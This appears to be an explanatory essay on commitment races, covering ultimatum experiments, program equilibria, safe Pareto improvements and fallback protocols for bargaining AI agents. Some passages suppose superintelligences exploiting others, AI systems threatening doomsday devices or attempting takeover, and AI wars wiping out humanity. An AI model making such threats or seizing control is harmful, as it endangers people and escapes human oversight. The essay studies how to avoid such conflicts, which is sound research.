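A model that Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund published in 2000 supports the idea that recognition matters. In the model, fairness evolves in the Ultimatum game if proposers can get some information about which deals a responder has accepted before. Accepting $1 today can then lead to low offers later, because future proposers may hear about it.

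Agents could also adjust their idea of fairness to the population around them. One participant in the 2013 thread thought such agents would be trivially exploitable. Another answered that this depends on the direction of the adjustment, since an agent might raise its claims against opponents who will accept them but never lower them when that would hurt it. Adjusting in this one-sided way does protect the agent, but it also means that a few opponents who yield can tempt it to ask for more.

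### How people respond to ultimatums

People refuse low offers often enough to make large demands unprofitable. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the Ultimatum game in 1982 as an experiment with two anonymous participants and real money. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, cites earlier work in which proposers offer about 40% on average and most recipients reject offers of 20% or less. Its own dataset has 96 observations of the simple game from 29 countries, and excludes experiments in which the same pairs played repeatedly, the participants weren't anonymous, or the proposer had less than about $4 to divide.

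*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises the pooled results of several meta-analyses. The average offer is 41.5% of the sum being divided, and the lowest offer that responders say they would accept averages 27.1%. Responders reject 16% of offers. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are for a tenth or less. The rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise, from very high for the lowest offers to about 4% for offers of half or more.

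Unlike people, a population of narrow consequentialists would accept any positive offer. In the experiment that Yudkowsky cites, 20% of people accepted a demand for $9. That demand would earn more on average than asking for $5 only if agents who always yield replaced more than about 44% of the responders. People accepted a $6 demand 79% of the time, so replacing about a fifth of them would make it worthwhile. Human refusals therefore deter extreme demands by a wide margin and moderate demands by a smaller one.

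Proposers in the Ultimatum game may make generous offers because they expect low ones to be refused, or because they want to be fair. The dictator game helps to separate these motives, because the recipient has to take whatever the proposer gives. Forsythe and colleagues found in 1994 that proposers offered significantly more in the Ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so fairness alone didn't explain their offers.

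*Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 ultimatum observations with 144 dictator observations. It finds that the less developed a country is, the weaker the evidence that people offer more when the recipient can refuse. This held for three measures of development. So at least in richer countries, proposers seem to moderate their demands partly because they expect refusals, as graded refusal requires. The data show no clear difference in poorer countries, but that doesn't prove there is none.

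The mix of responders also varies between places. Roth and colleagues ran ultimatum games in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia in 1991 and found the highest offers in the United States and Yugoslavia and the lowest in Israel. Schank and Miller note that the lowest acceptable offer varies greatly across societies. A demander that has learned what people accept in one society could therefore misjudge what people will accept in another.

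These experiments show that many people refuse binding demands even when they are anonymous and will not meet the same person again. They are weaker evidence about commitment races, because participants don't choose when to commit, since the experimenter decides who moves first. The responder also gives up little by refusing a low offer. Someone who turns down $1 to punish a greedy stranger might still give in if refusing would ruin them.

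### What selection does to refusers

If refusing an offer costs money, it is puzzling that people evolved to do it. Schank and Miller simulated populations, mostly of up to 10,000 agents, over 1,000 generations. Each agent inherited a fixed offer and a fixed minimum it would accept, both in steps of 10% of the money. Agents played the Ultimatum game with random partners and reproduced when they had accumulated enough resources.

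When any agent could meet any other and the first generation had random strategies, the minimum that agents would accept settled at about 11%, and the average offer ended up at roughly 20%. If the first generation instead offered and demanded nothing, the minimum rose only to 8–9%, and the average offer ended up at roughly 10%. Most agents had become yielders or nearly so, as one would expect if nobody can recognise refusers.

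When agents lived in groups capped at 20 to 100 members, played only within their group, and had to wait a minimum time between births, average offers rose to about 40% or more, well above the minimum that agents would accept. With groups of up to 20 and at least 150 games between births, the average offer and the minimum accepted were both slightly higher than in the human data. Group living without the minimum wait produced offers of only about 30%.

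Schank and Miller explain this by comparing the losses from generous offers with the losses from rejections. A minimum wait between births reduces the benefit of greed, because an agent that collects resources faster can't have children any sooner. Every rejection still destroys resources, so groups with few rejections have more children, split more often and last longer. Generous offers protect a group against the occasional member who demands a lot, so on this account a few refusers can make everyone around them more generous.

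The result doesn't hold under all conditions. If agents collected a few per cent more than they needed to reproduce, offers in large groups with long waits often fell back to the levels in populations without groups. With the smallest groups and the longest waits, a similar surplus could raise the average offer to as much as 87%. The model shows that group life can preserve refusal, but it doesn't show that this happened among our ancestors.

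It also doesn't test graded refusal, because each agent has a fixed limit and never decides at random. No agent gains by committing earlier than another, since all are born with their strategies. It is most useful here as a warning that refusal doesn't automatically win. When agents deal with anonymous strangers, selection can produce yielders, whose presence makes aggressive commitments worthwhile.

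### Do agents that understand the problem stop yielding?

In the thread under his essay, Kokotajlo wrote that an agent has a very strong incentive to adopt exploitative policies if it is confident of meeting consequentialists, in his narrow sense. If it instead expects many opponents with defences against exploitation, it has an incentive not to, because bullying would waste resources at best and might start damaging fights or lead others to gang up on the bully in advance. Kokotajlo expects the mix of agents to improve as they come to understand commitment races.

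He called consequentialism "a repulsor state, not an attractor state", meaning that agents which understand the problem tend to move away from consequentialism. He also thought realistic agents, biological or artificial, won't start out as narrow consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way. Their history will probably have given them some learned or evolved defences. People have faced similar situations before, for instance in cultures where anyone could swear an oath and would lose status by breaking it. The historical record shows how well different ideas of fairness worked.

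The calculations above support this argument only for yielders that others can recognise, which have a strong reason to become something else. A yielder that nobody can recognise gains nothing by changing, however well it understands the problem. The argument also doesn't establish what a yielder would become. Asking for a fair share is sensible when most others refuse, but if more than 5/9 of them yield, an agent that stops being a narrow consequentialist could do better by binding itself to demand $9.

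Wei Dai doubted that the defences were very good, replying that humans are "kind of terrible at this". Many people give in to unbacked threats, such as the threat of hell. Film heroes regularly give in too, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Most philosophers also seem inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dai asked why AI systems that learn from people how to handle threats, or defer to people, wouldn't be about as incompetent. They could be even worse, because many future threats will be unlike anything in human evolution or history.

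Whether a person yields depends on how much they would lose by refusing. People can reject an insulting $1 and still pay to save somebody they love, so Dai's examples don't contradict the ultimatum experiments. Even within the same population, the share of yielders in the formula will be higher when a demander can threaten something terrible than when it can only withhold a dollar.

Kokotajlo agreed that people are bad at this, but pointed out that society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. He added that governments do a much milder version of kidnapping for ransom when they jail people who don't pay their taxes.

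In the Ultimatum game, a third party can deter demands even when everybody yields. Asking a yielder for $9 gains $4 more than asking for $5. A $10 fine makes the $9 demand worse than asking for $5 if the demander expects to pay the fine more than 40% of the time. This only works if someone who isn't making such demands is strong enough to impose the fine.

Dai imagined a top tier of superintelligences that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Kokotajlo compared this to an elite ruling over the masses, which he thought was typically "not that bad". Dai thought it could be much worse, because today's exploiters have to keep people alive to work for them and can't make them so unhappy that they rebel. A superintelligence could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

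By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on more than their opening statements suggest. Kokotajlo accepted that AI systems that defer to people will handle threats about as well as people do, depending on which people they defer to. He thought there was a good chance this would be the reason if AI development on Earth leads to really nasty conflict. He attributed another large part of the risk, possibly a larger one, to people building naive consequentialists, knowingly or not. He still thought systems that *learn* from people could end up better than their teachers, depending on how they learn.

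Dai suggested two ways to improve the outlook. AI safety researchers seem to have better intuitions about such cases, since they more often favour taking one box, and they might influence what AI systems learn. People could also work out how philosophical reasoning works, so that AI systems could improve on human views. But he noted that this is also likely to be messy if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution.

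### Evidence from language models

Current language models learn largely from human writing, so they may have inherited the habits that worried Dai. There is still little evidence on whether they have. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk described plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. They would also include cases where a user specifically asks for a rash commitment.

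The agenda reports only an informal impression that the models of the time were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off. An agent that reasons badly about them could overlook a way to avoid conflict, but that doesn't show whether it would yield to a $9 demand, refuse it or make one.

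The agenda also raises a difficulty for Kokotajlo's idea of a repulsor. It states that attitudes about decision theory aren't self-correcting, so the attitudes of future systems may depend on those of earlier systems and the people who built them. An agent that accepts $1 because its decision theory recommends it has no failed prediction to learn from. It may notice that other agents earn more, but it still has to decide whether that comparison is relevant, and people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about that question.

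*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write strategies as computer programs. The model reads the opponent's program and repeatedly revises its own program to do as well as possible against it, using the resulting payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. The method solved several standard coordination games and a grid-based task in which agents gather food together.

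This is best-responding in the sense that matters to Kokotajlo, although Lin and colleagues didn't study threats or ultimatums. In the Ultimatum game, the same procedure would presumably favour whichever side had its program fixed first. For example, if the responder's program refuses any demand above $5, the demander's best reply is to ask for $5. The responder then has no incentive either to keep or to drop its refusal rule, because a program that accepts every demand would earn the same $5. If a later revision happened to remove the rule, the demander could ask for more in its next revision.

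The experiments show that people can use a language model to build agents that adapt to an opponent's code, but not that language models yield when left to themselves, because the researchers chose the procedure and told the model what to optimise. The tasks also reward coordination, so an agent that adapts to its partner helps both of them. Success on them could encourage developers to build more such agents, which would work well together but would yield to an opponent that had already committed to $9.

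## Conditional commitments and fallbacks that limit the damage

Sensible agents, and perhaps even narrow consequentialists, could race to make commitments without disaster if those commitments were conditional on each other, or if incompatible commitments led to a fallback milder than the worst outcome. Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to arrange either.

### A program that looks for its own copy

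In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with an exact copy of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". In this setup, each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before they act. The pair is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program, which is true of two copies of McAfee's.

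A CDT agent can use McAfee's program because the other program reads the code the agent submits, so the agent's choice of code causally affects what the other program does. An agent that would otherwise always defect risks nothing by switching to McAfee's program, unless some opponents treat the two programs differently.

The program is fragile, though. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out that two versions with trivial differences in their code would defect against each other. They compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

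The group, which included Yudkowsky, designed a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for a proof instead of simulating its opponent because two programs that simulated each other would never finish. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot cooperates when it finds that proof.

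FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it does cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues prefer another program, PrudentBot, which defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

### Which outcome to insist on

The Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious outcome for two programs to reach, but dividing $10 doesn't. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) study players whose strategies specify a response to each action the other might take. They prove that in a two-player game, such strategies can support any outcome that gives each player at least the most it could guarantee itself. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee itself −1 by swerving. The theorem therefore rules out the crash as an equilibrium, but allows both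 drivers to swerve or either one to go straight while the other swerves.

The players still have to choose strategies that fit together. For example, Ann might commit to going on holiday if Ben goes and staying at home if he doesn't, while Ben commits to doing the opposite of whatever Ann does. No outcome satisfies both commitments, and in the basic version of the model, this gives both players the worst payoff in the game.

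*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how programs that read each other can clash even over a meeting time. Ann's and Ben's AI assistants must agree on one of three slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, Ann and Ben both get nothing.

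Ben could submit a flexible program, which chooses slot 2 unless Ann's program always chooses slot 1, in which case it chooses slot 1 too. Suppose Ann thinks Ben has submitted this program with probability *q*, and otherwise a stubborn one that always chooses slot 2. If she submits a stubborn program that always chooses slot 1, her expected payoff is 3*q*, because they meet only if Ben's program is flexible. If she submits a flexible program, her expected payoff is 1 − *q*, because it matches a stubborn program's choice, but two flexible programs choose different slots. She therefore does better with a stubborn program if *q* is above 25%. If Ann and Ben each think the other is more than 25% likely to have submitted a flexible program, they both submit stubborn ones and don't meet.

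### Writing the exceptions in advance

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that he had undervalued conditional commitments. Committing early is dangerous only because an agent may be wrong about the world, so the agent can make its commitment depend on what it learns later, with clauses such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X".

Kokotajlo answered that the agent still has to decide which exceptions to include, and might need a very long time to think of all the right ones. While it is thinking, it may realise that a certain type of agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. If it is a coward, it will make an exception for that type of agent.

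The commenter replied that only people and badly built AI systems would do this, and that nothing that reliably takes one box in Newcomb's problem should. Kokotajlo pointed out that an EDT agent reliably takes one box and would still make the exception. The commenter then argued that functional and updateless decision theories have to solve this problem anyway, so allowing exceptions doesn't make it harder. That may be right, but allowing exceptions doesn't make the problem easier either.

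Another participant suggested that an agent commit to a bargaining procedure. When the agent met a future bargaining partner, the two would use everything they knew by then to agree on a description of the world, and would apply a standard such as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This way the agent could commit early and keep learning, although it would still have to decide in advance which standards to accept. Kokotajlo asked what would happen with reasonable agents that didn't want to agree on a description of the world. He also wanted a stronger reason to think the commitment was safe, because other commitments that once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

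The participant then proposed an escape clause that would let the agent depart from the procedure if its partner offered reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module". Kokotajlo liked this but thought the module should reason about universal principles and Schelling points, because a module that considered only which conclusion would lead to the best expected outcome would itself be a coward or a bully.

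Opponents can also leave an agent no time to use its escape clause. One commenter imagined an AI system that is buying a used car and calls off the deal if the seller thinks for more than ten computing cycles, so the seller can use only the responses it prepared earlier.

### Keeping the demands and changing the fight

Agents that can't rule out a clash may still be able to make it less destructive. Safe Pareto improvements do this without leaving any party worse off, whatever the original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They considered players who bargain through representatives, and assumed nothing about how likely the representatives were to play any particular way.

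The two AI systems in the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda have each locked in a demand for 60% of a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 70. War is then worth −20 to each. If they instead agree in advance to simulate the war and give the resource to the simulated winner, each expects 50. Neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

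Simulated conflict is a form of renegotiation in which agents make their usual demands but try to agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. In the agenda's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each can keep its demand and add a clause that takes effect only if the other has added one too. Under these clauses, if the demands clash, both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, so they still fight but don't destroy everything.

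An agent that is likely to be threatened can also design its successor to care about an additional, "surrogate" goal, so that others threaten this goal instead of what the agent originally valued. If somebody carries out the threat, it doesn't harm the original goals. Threateners have a reason to switch targets only if the successor is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate goal as to an equally credible threat against the original goals.

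Kokotajlo's two systems with rival definitions of bullying could use such a fallback without first settling which definition was right. The agenda mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent, but notes that the comparison has important limits.

### What the theorem guarantees

An agent that fears losing bargaining power may find a fallback unattractive in advance, even if the fallback would make everybody better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent would choose a fallback for its own benefit. In their model, players independently submit programs. Each player has beliefs about the other's program and maximises its expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs can be wrong, so the model includes agents that commit in ignorance and clash.

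Suppose Ann adds a renegotiation step to the program she would otherwise have used. If her program and Ben's would clash and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. If Ben's program has no such step, or proposes a different improvement, Ann's program acts as it would have without the step. Adding the step can't hurt Ann unless somebody treats her worse for it.

Ann and Ben might still propose different improvements and clash again, so the final version lets each program list several acceptable outcomes. In the meeting example, the least that Ben gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome is 1, so after a clash Ann's program can accept any outcome that gives him exactly 1, which includes slots 1 and 3. Ben's program can likewise accept slots 2 and 3. Slot 3 is on both lists, so they meet then and get 1 each instead of nothing.

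Ann can safely include slot 3 because it gives Ben 1, the same as he would get by conceding slot 1, so it doesn't reward him for being stubborn. If she offered him 2 after a clash, he would have a reason to clash. Her program also has to look at Ben's list before adding slot 3. Suppose the two programs would otherwise settle on a coin toss between slot 1 and not meeting, worth 1.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben. If she added slot 3 unconditionally and Ben's program also accepted it, the programs might choose it instead, and she would get only 1.

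The theorem states that, under the model's assumptions, players can always use programs of this kind without lowering their own expected payoffs. If both do, each gets at least its lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes, which is what it would get by conceding completely. In Chicken this minimum is −1, the payoff from swerving while the other driver goes straight. Two drivers whose commitments clash could each get −1 on average if they both swerved 99% of the time and crashed the other 1%.

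DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in games where interests partly conflict, because players can have beliefs that give them no reason to accept the other side getting more than that minimum. For two agents dividing $10, the guaranteed minimum is zero, since the worst Pareto-optimal outcome for each is the one where the other takes everything. The guarantee doesn't help them if a clash merely leaves the money unclaimed, but it does if they would otherwise fight a war that left both worse off than with nothing.

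In Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, each side prepares a descending series of bargains. This secures the same minimum if both sides use it. The theorem adds an argument that each side would choose to take part. The argument depends only on expected payoffs, so a narrow consequentialist could accept it when deciding how to commit.

The theorem requires that players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly and can use lotteries. When two programs look equally good, each player must prefer the one that accepts more outcomes after a clash. The players also need a shared rule for choosing among outcomes that both programs accept, although DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side has a reason to prefer one rule to another. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish it for offering a fallback.

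### Where the guarantee could fail

The agenda lists several weak points, including the published proof's assumption that agents commit independently. In a commitment race, an agent hopes to influence its opponent by announcing its commitment first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but hasn't checked the details.

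The assumption about punishment is also open to doubt. If Ann offers Ben a fallback only on condition that he doesn't bargain harder against people who offer one, he would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But Ben may not look at her conditions, for fear that studying her program closely would make him exploitable. He may notice only that she uses fallbacks, and demand more for that reason.

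The published version of the program is also flawed because it offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same general kind of renegotiation. An opponent therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively, which makes it harder to believe that nobody would punish the offer. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the problem, but researchers on the agenda had not yet confirmed this formally.

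A third difficulty is that agents may demand more because they have a fallback, much as people with insurance may take less care. Suppose that in the commitment stage of Chicken, a fallback gives two committed drivers −1 each instead of −100. If both still commit with probability 1/34, they do slightly better than before. But committing is now at least as good as waiting whatever the other driver does, and better if the other waits. If both drivers therefore always commit, each gets −1, well below the 1.91 they averaged without the fallback.

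To rule this out, each side has to verify what the other *would* have demanded in different circumstances, which is also what Clippy would have needed to know about Friendly. Researchers haven't settled which circumstances matter. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent accepts the fallback, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. Its demand doesn't depend on the opponent's actual choice, but it still depends on the agent's own expectation that the fallback would protect it.

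Agents or their developers could also rule out fallbacks by accident. The agenda describes a hypothetical case in which developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the surviving system could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval if no humans were left to ask.

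Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, because the agent that sets the demands should have something to lose from threats. So an agent may have reason to commit to a fallback early, even if it should wait to commit to a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It also warns that attempts to discourage rash commitments could delay useful ones.

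### Letting drivers catch the steering wheel

The Boomerang protocol, proposed in response to Kokotajlo's essay, delays when a commitment becomes binding. Agents register each commitment on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time. The commitment then stays tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent can withdraw it.

Before the waiting period ends, each agent submits a sealed final decision. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so an agent can't use the waiting period to convince others that it will keep its commitment. Only the agent that committed later can make its decision depend on the other's.

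In the proposal's example, Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into a game of Chicken. Bob doesn't notice, and throws out his own a second later. Each wheel comes back after a minute, like a boomerang, and its owner can catch it. Alice decides not to catch hers. Bob's sealed decision is to catch his unless Alice catches hers, so he catches it and swerves, and they don't crash.

Another rule lets the first agent make its decision depend on a later offer, if the second agent allows it. Bob might offer that if Alice stops her car, he will stop too, publicly declare her the tougher driver and pay her a small sum. If she accepts, both do better than if she had driven on and he had swerved.

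With the payoffs used so far, the protocol makes the race similar to a coin toss. If both drivers commit and each is equally likely to be first, each gets 5 half the time and −1 the other half, or 2 on average. Committing is now better than waiting whatever the other driver does, since it brings 5 instead of 2 against a driver who waits and an average of 2 instead of −1 against one who commits. Both should therefore race, and each gets the same payoff on average as if both had waited.

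This works only if whoever comes second gives way. Bob could still refuse to catch his wheel, hoping that Alice will lose her nerve and catch hers. Agents could also make binding commitments elsewhere. The proposal's author thinks the hardest part would be getting the operators of a shared system to adopt the rules.

The protocol also relies on clock time, but Kokotajlo's race happens in logical time. If everyone can predict that Ann's program will demand $9 and never withdraw, she has in effect committed before registering anything.

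### Destroying part of the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a way to limit the damage without a shared system. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Each side commits to a share of a pie before looking at the other's commitment. If both claim 51%, each first destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round increases both shortfalls by less than the last, and both sides end up with 47%.

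The same rule gives the following results for larger claims:

| Each side claims | Each side keeps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

Once the claims overlap, a side loses one percentage point for every extra point it claims, and the other side loses two. If Ann claims 50% and Ben claims 60%, she keeps 30% and he keeps 40%. If Ben had claimed 50%, both would have kept 50%, so his higher claim loses him 10 points and loses Ann 20.

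A milder penalty also makes greed less risky. Suppose Ben is choosing between claiming 50% and 70%, and thinks Ann will claim either 30% or 50%. If any overlap destroyed the whole pie, claiming 70% would be worthwhile only if the chance of her claiming 30% was above 5/7, or about 71%. Under proportional destruction, he keeps 30% if he is wrong, so a chance above 50% is enough. (This ignores what they do with any unclaimed pie.)

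The essay originally used the scheme to argue that agents wouldn't have to race at all. On this view, an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before reading the other side's commitment and before using so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline would force a rash decision, and superintelligences would choose claims that fitted together well.

The essay's author soon became less confident. On 13 April 2025, the author wrote that agents might accidentally imagine each other too accurately before committing, and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Three days later, the author added the possible flaw about yielding to rocks whose makers hadn't foreseen the yielding, and said only that if both sides race and their claims overlap slightly, the scheme should keep the overlap from turning into a disaster.

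### Who races when clashes are less costly

These devices reduce the damage from a clash, but they don't settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky over which agents race. Under the Boomerang protocol, a driver who expects the second driver to give way would be foolish not to race. Yudkowsky's description of racers as idiots fits agents that risk a real crash much better than agents competing for the better side of a safe bargain.

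The fallback in Chicken could encourage racing or end it, depending on how the other driver responds. Suppose Ben waits and sees that Ann has committed to going straight, with a fallback that gives both of them −1 if he refuses to swerve. Swerving would also give him −1, so even a narrow consequentialist has no reason to prefer it. If drivers in his position swerve anyway, Ann gains by committing. If they refuse, she gets −1 instead of the 2 she could have had by waiting, so nobody has a reason to commit first.

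If Ann expects Ben to refuse, she can leave the fallback out of her commitment. Refusing would then mean a crash, so Ben would swerve if he were a narrow consequentialist, and Ann would gain by committing after all. If he used graded refusal instead, he would still swerve slightly too rarely for her to gain by committing.
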